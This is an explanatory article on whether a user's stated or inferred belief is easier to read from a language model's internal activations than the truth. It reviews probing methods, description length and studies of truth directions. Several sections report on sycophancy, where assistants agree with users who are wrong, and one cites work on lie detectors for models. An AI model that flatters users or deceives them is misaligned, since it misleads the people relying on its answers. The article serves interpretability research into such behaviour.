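# Is what the user believes more decodable inside language models than what is true?

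## What is being compared, and how ease of decoding is measured

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text using a very large sample of it. Companies turn such a network into an assistant by training it a second time, on judgments of which responses people prefer. The resulting assistants often agree with users who are wrong, a fault researchers call sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) points out that sycophancy often increases during this second round of training, which is meant to make models better behaved.

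Language models may agree with users partly because the people who judge their responses like to hear that they are right. Another possible explanation involves the model's internal activity, which carries information about which statements are true and about what the user thinks. If the user's view is easier to pick up, the model might learn to agree with the user before it learns to say what is true, even with fair-minded judges. Researchers can test the premise of this explanation by checking whether the user's belief is easier to decode from a model than the truth.

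The definitions in this section all use one example. A user writes, "I think Sydney is the capital of Australia. Is it?" The capital is Canberra.

### Four things to look for

The simplest target to decode is whether a statement is true. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false, regardless of what any model or user believes. Another target is the model's own belief, meaning what it treats as true when no user opinion is present. A current assistant asked neutrally for Australia's capital will answer Canberra, so its belief matches the fact, but on an obscure question it may settle on a wrong answer.

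*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses a workable test of what a model believes by default. It asks the ordinary assistant the same question five times, with no incentive to lie, and checks whether the stance stays the same. The study then dropped every question the assistant got wrong. That makes sense for catching lies, but the model's belief matches the fact on every remaining question, so no score on them can show whether a classifier detects the belief or the fact.

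User belief can also mean two things. The stated user belief is the opinion in the prompt, here "I think Sydney is the capital". An inferred user belief is one that the model attributes to the user without the prompt stating it. If the message were instead "I land in Sydney on Monday. Can I walk from the harbour to the federal parliament?", a reader would guess that the user thinks Sydney is the capital, even though the message never mentions a capital. Shapira and colleagues make the same distinction between a user who writes that climate change is a hoax and one who asks why the "so-called experts" lie about it. A model can copy a stated belief from the prompt, but inferring an unstated one takes knowledge of the world and a step of reasoning.

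Models can confuse what the user believes with what is true. Nguyen and Salim, in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026), gave ten open models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, even when X is false. Across "believe" and three similar verbs, the models answered correctly for only 48.3% of the false claims, largely because they answered whether X was true instead. Adding an instruction not to fact-check raised the figure to 80.7%, so the models evidently had the user's belief available all along. Researchers who want to find that belief inside a model likewise need to make sure their labels record what the user believes rather than whether the claim is true.

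### Activations, probes and steering

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studies Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 28 layers and 2,048 numbers per activation. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the activation at the question mark in "Is it?" can reflect everything the user has written so far.

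A linear probe is a simple classifier that works on these vectors. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability:

p(label = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

h is the activation, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. To build a probe for the stated belief, a researcher collects prompts in which the user affirms a claim and prompts in which the user denies it, records the activation at the same layer and token each time, and fits w and b. If the probe predicts the labels of prompts it did not train on, the belief is decodable.

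Two common ways to choose w are logistic regression, which searches for the weights that give the right labels high probability, and the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other. As Sadeghi and Becker explain in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the results can point in different directions because the difference of means ignores how widely examples within a class scatter, while a direction built to separate the classes tilts away from axes along which they scatter a lot.

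The usual score for a probe is its accuracy, the share of labels it gets right. Several recent studies of truth and sycophancy instead use AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For example, if two true statements score 2.1 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.9 and −1.0, the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same even if they all shift upwards on a new kind of text, where a fixed cut-off between "true" and "false" would fail.

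Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, in *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), warn that a poor choice of layer or token can make a signal look absent when it is there. They trained probes to predict the next move of a model finding its way through a grid. In one model, GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy hardly changed between layers 11 and 20, but it was 12 to 16 percentage points higher with well-chosen tokens than with random ones at every layer. In the Sydney example, a weak result at the word "Sydney" would therefore not rule out a strong one at the end of the question.

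Steering goes the other way and changes the activation to see what happens to the output. In Sadeghi and Becker's version the new activation is h + a‖h‖w, where w is a direction of length one, ‖h‖ is the length of the original vector and a sets the strength of the push. A researcher might add the direction for "the user thinks it is Sydney" and see whether the answer moves towards yes. A strong enough push along any direction will disturb a model, so they compare directions only at strengths that alter its predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. (The direction that reads a concept best is often not the one that steers it best.)

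Steering is necessary because a model may not use everything that a probe can find. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) probed models for their running estimate of a user's unstated preferences about flights. How far the decoded estimate was from the ideal one did not predict how far the model's choices were from ideal. The paper rightly does not conclude that the estimate plays no part in those choices, because the probes could not show whether it does.

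### Preference training scores responses

In preference training, judges compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, which Shapira and colleagues analyse, the probability that response y beats response y′ on prompt x is

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

where r is the reward and σ the same S-shaped function that turns a probe's sum into a probability. Now suppose that some part of the reward depends on the prompt alone, for instance a bonus whenever the user has mentioned Sydney. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both collect the bonus, and the subtraction removes it. "The user said Sydney" can't by itself favour one response over another.

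What can favour one is a relation between the response and something else. Shapira and colleagues write agreement as A(x, y), a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly response y endorses the view that prompt x conveys. Correctness is a relation too, between the response and the world. Two possible users and two possible responses keep the candidates apart:

| User thinks the capital is | Response names | "User said Sydney" | Response matches the user | Response is correct |
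|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Sydney | yes | yes | no |
| Sydney | Canberra | yes | no | yes |
| Canberra | Sydney | no | no | no |
| Canberra | Canberra | no | yes | yes |

No column on the right predicts any other, so a probe could score perfectly on "user said Sydney" and only at chance on whether the response matches the user.

Decoding what the user believes and decoding whether a response agrees with it differ more than they may seem to. Suppose an activation holds only the user's city along one direction and the response's city along another. No weighted sum of those two values picks out the cases where they match, because a match can mean Sydney twice or Canberra twice. A linear probe will find the match only if an earlier layer has already computed it. A model must register the user's view to agree with it on purpose, but that view is only one input to agreement, just as the truth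 of the claim in the prompt is only one input to whether the response is correct. A fair comparison sets the user's view against the truth of the claim, or the response's agreement against its correctness. Comparing "the user said Sydney" with "this response is correct" is unfair because the first is a single input, which is easier to decode than a full relation like the second.

There is some evidence that relations account for less of a network's activity than plain properties do. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), trained image networks to report the properties of one object and to judge whether two other objects had the same properties. At the last layer that still kept the image's spatial layout, the plain properties accounted for more of the activity than the same-or-different relations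 did. The difference had mostly disappeared one stage later, and these were small networks trained on artificial pictures, so the result is at most weak evidence about language models.

### Why accuracy is a poor yardstick

Training a probe for each feature and comparing their accuracies is a poor way to find which is easier to decode when both probes score near the maximum, because there is little room left to rank them. This happens often. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a probe for claims affected by a conflict between the prompt and the model's memory reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. On the same material, a probe for a less interesting distinction, which version of the text the model was processing, reached 1.00 at every layer.

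A probe can also score highly by memorising labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They then assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these labels, which a probe can only memorise. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the second would have done almost as well if ELMo had contained no grammar.

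In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov found that accuracy can be misleading. Their probe on ELMo's lowest layer was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but it had to learn more to predict the random labels.

### Description length

Voita and Titov measure that effort by treating a probe as a way to send labels in as few bits as possible. The sender and receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The number of bits used is the description length, often abbreviated MDL for minimum description length.

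In the prequential, or online, version the labels go out in blocks. No probe exists yet when the first block leaves, so each of its labels costs log₂K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. For yes-or-no labels that is one bit each. Both sides then train the same probe on the first block, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the second. They retrain on both blocks before the third goes out, and carry on in this way to the end. A label to which the current probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions are almost free and confident mistakes are expensive. The total is

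L = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i + 1 | activations of block i + 1)

where t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probe trained on blocks 1 to i.

This example uses invented probabilities for two features, with 32 yes-or-no labels split into blocks of 8, 8 and 16. For the easier feature, the probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 after training on one block and 0.97 after two. For the harder feature, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8.

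| Block | Labels | Easier feature (bits) | Harder feature (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 × 1 = 8.00 | 8 × 1 = 8.00 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 × 0.152 = 1.22 | 8 × 0.737 = 5.90 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 × 0.044 = 0.70 | 16 × 0.322 = 5.15 |
| Total | 32 | 9.92 | 19.05 |

All four probabilities are above one half, so both probes label every example in the second and third blocks correctly, for an accuracy of 100%. The harder feature still takes nearly twice as many bits to encode, because its probe needed more examples before it assigned high probabilities to the correct labels.

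The same thing happened with real data. On ELMo's lowest layer, Voita and Titov measured a description length of 173 kilobits for the parts of speech and 302 for the random labels, although accuracy was higher for the random labels. Accuracy put the two tasks in the wrong order for eight of the ten probe designs they tried on that layer, and description length did so for none.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues call this property extractability in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021), and use it to predict which features a model will rely on after further training. In their example, a classifier may learn to detect both that the word "dog" occurs in a sentence and that "dog" is the subject of "run", but the first is surely easier. In a test with sequences of ten numbers, a small network needed 0.29 kilobits to learn whether the number 1 occurred and 398 kilobits to learn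 whether the first number equalled the last. The second feature is a relation, much like agreement between a response and a user. Its 398 kilobits is also more than encoding the labels would have taken without a classifier, because classifiers trained on the early blocks overfitted and made confident mistakes.

Raw bit counts depend on the number of labels, so Mendelson and Belinkov, in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021), divide the bits needed to send the labels without a probe by the bits needed with one. In the worked example, this compression ratio is 32 / 9.92, or 3.2, for the easier feature and 1.7 for the harder one. Even a flawless probe could not exceed 4 here, because the first block always takes 8 bits. Ratios are therefore comparable only between datasets of the same size sent in the same blocks.

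Another version, the variational code, penalizes the size of the probe directly instead of its slow start. Voita and Titov found that the two codes gave results that agreed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites other experiments in which the variational code gave much looser estimates. The online code also needs no special kind of probe, so it is the more practical choice.

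In both versions, ease depends on the probe as well as the activations. In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021), Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues object to equating "linear" with "easy to extract". A small neural probe may easily learn a curved boundary that a linear probe cannot, and linear probes can also overfit. They propose trying many kinds of probe for each task and keeping the one with the highest Bayesian evidence, a score that rewards fit and penalises needless flexibility. Results from linear probes therefore show only how easily linear probes can decode a feature, but they are still useful if both features are tested with the same kind of probe.

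### Other yardsticks

A feature can also be prominent in the sense that it accounts for much of what varies in the activations. Lampinen and colleagues measure this by turning the usual probe around and predicting the activation from the feature. If φ is the activation, with its average subtracted, f the value of the feature and W the best linear predictor, the share of variance is

R² = average of [1 − ‖W f − φ‖² / ‖φ‖²]

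*Representation biases* (2025) describes small networks trained to report two features of the same input. One feature copied a single input value, and the other depended on whether the sum of four other values was odd. The networks got both right on new data, but the simple feature accounted for far more of the variance in their activations. A researcher who looked only at the largest patterns in the activations would have missed the odd-sum feature, even though the network computed it perfectly.

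Prominence and decodability can come apart in language models as well. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probed two chat models for whether a response had given in to the user. The direction that best separated the two kinds of response carried 0.1% of the variance in Gemma-3-12B and 84.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. Their probes nevertheless scored at least as well on Gemma, with AUROCs of 0.98 for factual disputes and 0.93 for matters of opinion, against 0.91 and 0.92 on Llama. (This is the variance along a direction, which includes scatter that has nothing to do with sycophancy, so the figures are not comparable with R².)

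Transfer to new data is a stricter test. In the factual disputes of Baez and colleagues, the user was always wrong, so only the top two rows of the Sydney table occurred. In those rows, "matches the user" and "is incorrect" apply to the same answers, and a probe may have learned either. Questions of opinion have no correct answer, so the two labels no longer coincide. A probe trained on factual disputes scored 0.91 on opinions in Gemma, which suggests it had found something like agreement, or at least the wording of agreement. In Llama the score was 0.61, not far above guessing.

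Transfer matters for truth probes too, because researchers often train them on bare statements and then apply them to conversations. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested this transfer and found AUROCs of 0.92 in one chat model and 0.99 in another. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe after the model's first answer, froze it, and tracked its score after the user replied. If a new probe were fitted at each turn, a change in the score could come from either the probe or the model.

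The last measure is the effect of steering, the only one of these that bears on whether a model uses a feature. However, an answer that flips easily is not evidence that the feature is prominent. Lampinen and colleagues could flip their networks' answers for the hard feature with much smaller pushes than for the easy one, because a feature that spans a small range in the network's representations needs only a small push to cross it.

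### Controls for a fair comparison

Random labels show how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Hewitt and Liang subtract a probe's accuracy on random labels from its accuracy on real ones and call the difference selectivity, which is 26.0 for their linear probe and 4.5 for their probe with a hidden layer. Shuffling works best when it leaves the suspected shortcut in place. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels only among states from the same position in the chain of reasoning, because its probes could have been reading that position. All 50 probes still outperformed their controls with shuffled labels. For the Sydney question, the equivalent is to shuffle "response is correct" separately among users who said Sydney and users who said Canberra. A probe that relied on the user's opinion would then do no better than its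 control.

Text-only baselines check whether the words of the prompt already reveal the answer. The usual baseline is a classifier that uses only which words occur, with rare words weighted more heavily (TF-IDF). *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports four figures for a task with ten emotions: 10.0% by chance, 10.6% with shuffled labels, 54.6% from word counts and 63.6% from the best probe. The best probe was far above chance but only nine points above word counts. Kazei compared each probe with the strongest of four text-only baselines. Activations were 7.4 points better than text at predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B was about to refuse a question or answer it wrongly. They were at best about 3 points better at predicting whether its answer would be correct, which is within the noise.

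This control affects the two sides of the comparison differently. Word counts will detect a stated belief such as "I think Sydney is the capital" almost perfectly, so the activations add almost nothing, and by Kazei's standard a probe for that belief provides no evidence about the model's inner workings. The belief is still extremely easy to decode, and a model in training could still exploit it. The margin over the text baseline is therefore the right measure of whether a model has worked something out, as it must with an inferred belief or a fact. Description length is the right measure of ease of decoding, reported with the text baseline so that readers can see when a probe is only detecting words.

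For a fair comparison, both features should come from the same model, layer, token and examples, with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. Mendelson and Belinkov balanced their probing data so that a feature would not look easier to decode merely because it was common in the original dataset. The features should also have the same number of possible values. Lampinen and colleagues found that features with more values tend to account for more of the variance near a network's output, which would favour "which city did the user name?" over a yes-or-no question about correctness.

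Each feature can be decoded from its own best layer, as long as the test examples are not used to choose it. *Why2Speak* (2026) picks its layers using only the training data, because the top score out of dozens of layers is partly luck. Kazei estimates that comparing the best of 29 layers with the best of four baselines would produce a slightly positive margin even if the activations contained no information.

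## How easily truth can be read from activations

Most current work on truth directions starts from Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). The paper studies LLaMA-2, an open model family from Meta, at three sizes: 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It uses statements that the models could almost certainly judge true or false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and its prompts contain no opinions. The results therefore show how readable truth is under close to the most favourable conditions.

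### Finding a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark's main dataset has two statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]" for each large city, one with the right country and one with a wrong one. They drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each appears as a right answer, so a statement ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than one ending in another country. Other datasets contain English translations of Spanish words, number comparisons ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"), statements with "not" inserted, or pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or".

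"The Geometry of Truth" tested where a model represents whether a statement is true. The model was given the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked to label it TRUE or FALSE. One activation at a time was then replaced with the corresponding activation from a run on the true statement that Toronto is in Canada. Replacing activations at the city's name changed the answer, as did replacing them at the end of the prompt, just before the model replies. Replacements at the statement's last word and the full stop after it also affected the answer. "The Geometry of Truth" trained its probes on activations at the full stop, which can reflect the whole sentence.

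Mass-mean probing, the method they introduced, uses the difference of means between true statements (μ⁺) and false ones (μ⁻):

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

A new statement with activation x, measured from the overall average, gets the probability σ(θᵀx). If it comes from the same dataset as the training statements, a corrected formula does better:

p(true) = σ(θᵀ Σ⁻¹ x)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how activations scatter around the average of their own class.

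An invented example with two numbers per activation shows what the correction does. True statements average (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), so θ is (2, 0). Sentence length moves both numbers up or down together with a variance of 1, and each number also has independent noise with a variance of 0.1. Suppose a long false sentence lands at (0.5, 1.5). The plain probe uses only the first number, which is positive, so it classifies the sentence as true. The corrected score is proportional to 1.1 × 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.95, so the corrected probe classifies it as false. In effect, the correction uses the second number to estimate the effect of length and subtracts that effect from the first.

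The corrected probe classifies better, but its direction is no longer the one along which activations shift when a statement is true rather than false. Marks and Tegmark therefore used the uncorrected θ for steering and for testing on new datasets. Logistic regression tends towards the corrected direction, so it may be poor for steering even when it classifies well.

### Transfer and steering

A probe trained only on number comparisons labelled Spanish translations with 97% accuracy in both the 13B and the 70B model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared this with a classifier that saw only the statements' words and letter sequences. Trained on the same comparisons, the classifier scored 49% on the translations but 99% on held-out "larger than" statements, presumably because a sentence that opens with "ninety-eight" is usually true. A high score within that dataset is therefore weak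 evidence that a probe detects truth, but wording does not easily explain the transfer to Spanish.

Larger models had more general truth directions. In the 7B model, number comparisons clustered by superficial features such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13B model, true comparisons separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. The two kinds of statement shared a truth direction only in the 70B model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also offers preliminary evidence that only more capable models have consistent truth directions.

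To test whether the model uses the direction, Marks and Tegmark added θ to the activations around the full stop of false statements, subtracted it from those of true ones, and had the model label each statement TRUE or FALSE. They measured how far this shifted the model's probability of TRUE minus its probability of FALSE, as a fraction of the usual gap between true and false statements. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones, or true statements FALSE as confidently as it does false ones. They tested every direction on Spanish translations, which were in none of the training sets below.

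| Direction from | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and their negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| City statements and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The two methods classified the translations about equally well, but in the 13B model the mass-mean direction was far better at changing the answer. In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated the 13B experiment with their own software and got 0.88 and 0.98. Their probe accuracies matched the original less closely, differing by up to 10.5 percentage points.

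### Negation

Marks and Tegmark wrote partly in reply to *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), which argued that existing probes fail to generalise in very basic ways. Levinstein and Herrmann tested a supervised method and contrast-consistent search, which needs no truth labels. On a 30B LLaMA model, they trained six supervised probes on plain statements, and five did worse than chance on negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

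A probe whose output was unrelated to truth in negated statements would score about 50% on them. A score below that means the probe is detecting a feature that correlates positively with truth in plain statements and negatively in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this feature is close association between words. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, so the probe would label "Paris is in France" as true, but it would label "Paris is not in France" as true for the same reason.

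Using a larger model did not fix this. A mass-mean probe trained only on plain city statements classified about 75% of the negated ones correctly in the 13B model and 37% in the 70B model. Training on both kinds of statement helps, because association then gives the wrong answer half the time and the probe has to rely on something else.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that language models represent truth along two directions in their activations. One direction separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated, and the other reverses under negation. Their classifier, which accounts for this, distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

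They looked at a single layer, though, and the results change with depth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes at every layer of four chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on plain city statements were nearly perfect on other statements of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. In the middle layers, they got both kinds right.

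Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lay along each of the two axes. At layer 7, the axis that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general axis accounted for more than the other. The plane therefore looks like a stage in the computation at which the model has only partly separated truth from negation.

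However, truth is not always easier to read from later layers. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that accuracy peaked in the middle layers of every model it tested. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of small models, found that some components write against the truth direction, which makes truth harder to read. Removing that part of their output restored readability in 17 of 18 interventions, while removing a random direction had no effect.

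### True text and likely text

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, so a truth probe might only be measuring how probable a sentence is. Truth and probability are hard to tell apart in plain statements. The log-probability LLaMA-2-70B gives a statement correlates with its truth at 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations. The transfer from numbers to Spanish therefore can't show which one the probe measures, since a detector of probable text would also do well on the translations.

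Negated statements can help distinguish a probe that detects truth from one that detects likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives France the highest probability of any country, and across negated translations the correlation between probability and truth is −0.89. A detector of likely text would get most of these translations wrong. Mass-mean probes trained on plain and negated city statements got 96% of the translations right in the 13B model and 99% in the 70B model. Garg's classifier, which used only wording, scored 50%.

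Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to detect likely text. They had a model write passages that were not factual claims, and ended each with either the most probable next token or the hundredth most probable. When used to separate true statements from false ones, these probes did well on plain translations but worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. So the models represent something about truth that probability doesn't capture.

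The steering evidence is weaker on this point. The direction for likely text also had a large effect on the model's verdicts, moving them by 0.70 of the gap for false statements in the 13B model (last row of the table). Marks and Tegmark ran every steering test on plain translations, where truth and likelihood nearly coincide, and they could not fully explain the result. The same test on negated translations would be much more informative.

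*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) explains why a text predictor would represent truth, using a simplified version of the transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. If the text so far has been true, the model predicts the next word better by relying on its stored knowledge. In this toy model, false text produces a longer vector than true text, and a standard step that rescales vectors turns the difference into one that a linear probe can read. The paper proves that no linear probe could separate the two without that step.

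Although truth is not the same as likelihood, it seems to be easiest to read in likely text. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) rewrote true and false statements with typos, unusual word order, negation or a translation into French or Spanish. They trained new probes on each version, so that no probe was tested on a style it had not been trained on. On the original wording, probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. Scores fell as the wording became less probable, even for multiple-choice questions that the model could answer correctly.

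### Beyond simple facts

Truth is much harder to read from activations when a statement takes several steps to check. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations did contain part of the information, but in a different direction. Arithmetic followed the same pattern. Probes worked well on sums with one operation, but those trained on two operations stayed below an AUROC of 0.65 on three.

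The prompt also affects how easily probes can read truth. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the original, and probes trained on bare statements lost much of their accuracy at some layers. But probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to facts when both the training and test prompts included such a question. The user in the Sydney example also asks a question, so a probe trained on bare statements may understate how readable the truth is there.

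Scores are lower again for answers the model writes itself. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, had three small chat models answer quiz questions, added the word "True" or "False" after each answer, and trained probes to predict whether the added word was right. The best linear probes had AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.71, and small neural probes 0.69 to 0.76.

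That label depends on how the added word relates to the answer, which makes it hard for a linear probe to detect, just like agreement between a response and a user. But neural probes that predicted correctness directly, with no added word, also scored only 0.62 to 0.77. One likely reason is that a model's own mistakes are answers it rated as plausible, so they are harder to detect than a false statement like "Denver is in Vietnam."

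### Model size and training data

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured how easily truth can be read from activations with different model sizes and numbers of labelled examples. They built about 1.15 million statements from Wikidata, a public database of facts, covering 37 relations such as birthplace, place of burial and political party. Each true statement has a false twin that differs only in the answer. For example, the false twin of "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" uses "Marine Corps", which is the right answer for someone else. The test statements use relations absent from the training data, so a probe can't succeed by learning what true birthplaces look like.

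The main probe reads every layer and token. Its error, defined as 1 − AUROC, fell smoothly with size across seven Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. With N as the number of parameters in billions, the error after a million labels was roughly

E(N) = 0.15 × N^−0.22

so doubling the size of the model removes about 14% of the error. With only D labels, the error is higher:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × 3400 / (3400 + D√N)

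The 0.5 in the formula is the error from guessing. With 1,000 labels, the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.56 for the smallest model and 0.82 for the largest. These figures are rough, since the formula misses the measured errors by 0.03 on average, but the difference between the models is much larger than that. When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, it took 8,200 labels for the smallest model to get halfway from guessing to its best score, and 240 for the largest. The number of labels needed is close to what description length measures. The drop suggests that truth becomes much easier to extract as models grow, and the best scores also improve.

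The size of the gain varies by family, with a doubling of model size removing 24% of the error in Qwen3.5 and 7% in Ministral-3. A simpler probe that reads one layer at the last token follows a similar pattern and does better than the all-layer probe when labels are scarce. On Qwen2.5-32B, the all-layer probe overtook it only at about 9,100 labels. Training a model as an assistant doesn't seem to make truth harder to read, since the last-token probe had a lower error on the chat version of Qwen2.5 than on the base version at every size.

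Some of this error probably reflects facts the models never learned, rather than a failure to read what they know, because Wu and Wei sampled obscure subjects as well as famous ones. Scores can also be inflated in two of the test relations, where some answers can be guessed from spelling. A classifier that saw only the text reached an AUROC of 0.85 on given names.

The AUROC is now close to 1, even in an 8B model, when the facts are well known and plainly worded and the prompt contains no opinion. Wu and Wei's all-layer probe was tested on a wider range of facts, with relations it had never seen. With a million training labels for each model, it reached 0.82 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.944 on the largest.

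## Whether truth probes read the facts or the model's own belief

Researchers trained the probes in the previous section on statements labeled true or false according to the facts, and mostly tested them on facts the models knew. A probe that reads only a model's beliefs would do well on these tests. If the model is right about 98 of 100 statements, a probe that reads its beliefs perfectly would score 98% on truth.

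Suppose one model believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia and a weaker one believes it is Sydney. The table compares the two labels for each model.

| | True statement: "The capital is Canberra" | False statement: "The capital is Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | Fact: true. Belief: true. | Fact: false. Belief: false. |
| Model is wrong | Fact: true. Belief: false. | Fact: false. Belief: true. |

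Only statements that the model gets wrong separate fact from belief, and these are the ones that *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* discarded.

A probe has no direct access to facts, because it reads activations that the model computes from the prompt and its weights. If a probe classifies "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as false inside a model that answers Sydney, the model may hold the right answer somewhere and fail to output it. The model may also be unsure, or the probe may have learned the fact from its training labels.

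### Implanted false beliefs

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such cases by training Llama 3.3 70B on 24 false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 machine-written documents consistent with it, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. They then trained a standard truth probe on correctly labeled general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted claim and the fact it replaced.

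For most claims, the probe classified the falsehood as true and the real fact as false. The main exceptions were egregiously false claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. This is the best evidence that a truth probe tracks what the model treats as true, even when all the probe's training labels were correct.

However, a system prompt that argued for a false claim also reversed the probe's verdicts, although models that had only the prompt often abandoned the claim when challenged. A truth probe can therefore pick up a shallow commitment as well as a firm one. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained specifically to find falsehoods implanted through training on documents still recognised most of them, missing only the most plausible. Slocum and colleagues caution that the model may still have believed these falsehoods, because the machine-written documents contained more words of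 surprise than ordinary text and the probe may have detected that difference.

### Mistakes models make on their own

Natural mistakes are harder to interpret, because a model may be confident in one wrong answer and guessing at another. To separate these cases, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, sampled 30 answers to each trivia question from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict the pattern of the samples from the activations for one answer. The probes detected when a model gave more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 for detecting when it kept giving the same wrong answer.

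*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found the same weakness in reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters, where a probe did not detect wrong answers that the model gave consistently. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) suggests this happens because some wrong answers come from associations the model has learned, and the activations behind them largely overlap with those behind correct answers. Wrong answers without such associations form their own clusters, so probes catch these guesses easily but often miss false beliefs that come from learned associations.

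Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, compared probes with text outputs on the same claims in 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They set both methods to accept the same share of claims. For an average pair of models, both outputs accepted 13.3% of the false claims, while both probes accepted 9.1%. The probes' figure was lower because they were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated across models as the outputs' errors (0.28 against 0.25). Misconceptions that models share and probes inherit would explain this correlation, although some claims may just be hard for any probe.

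Gorbett and colleagues also paired each claim with its opposite. For yes-or-no questions about a passage, they examined the false claims that two models' mass-mean probes both classified as true. In 73% of these cases, both probes also classified the true opposite as false, as they would if both models held the false belief. These probes had trained on both claims in each pair, which encourages consistent classifications. The share was 50% for probes trained on only one claim per pair. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning, so the probes read what a model believes before it reasons about the question.

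### Whether activations hold more than the output

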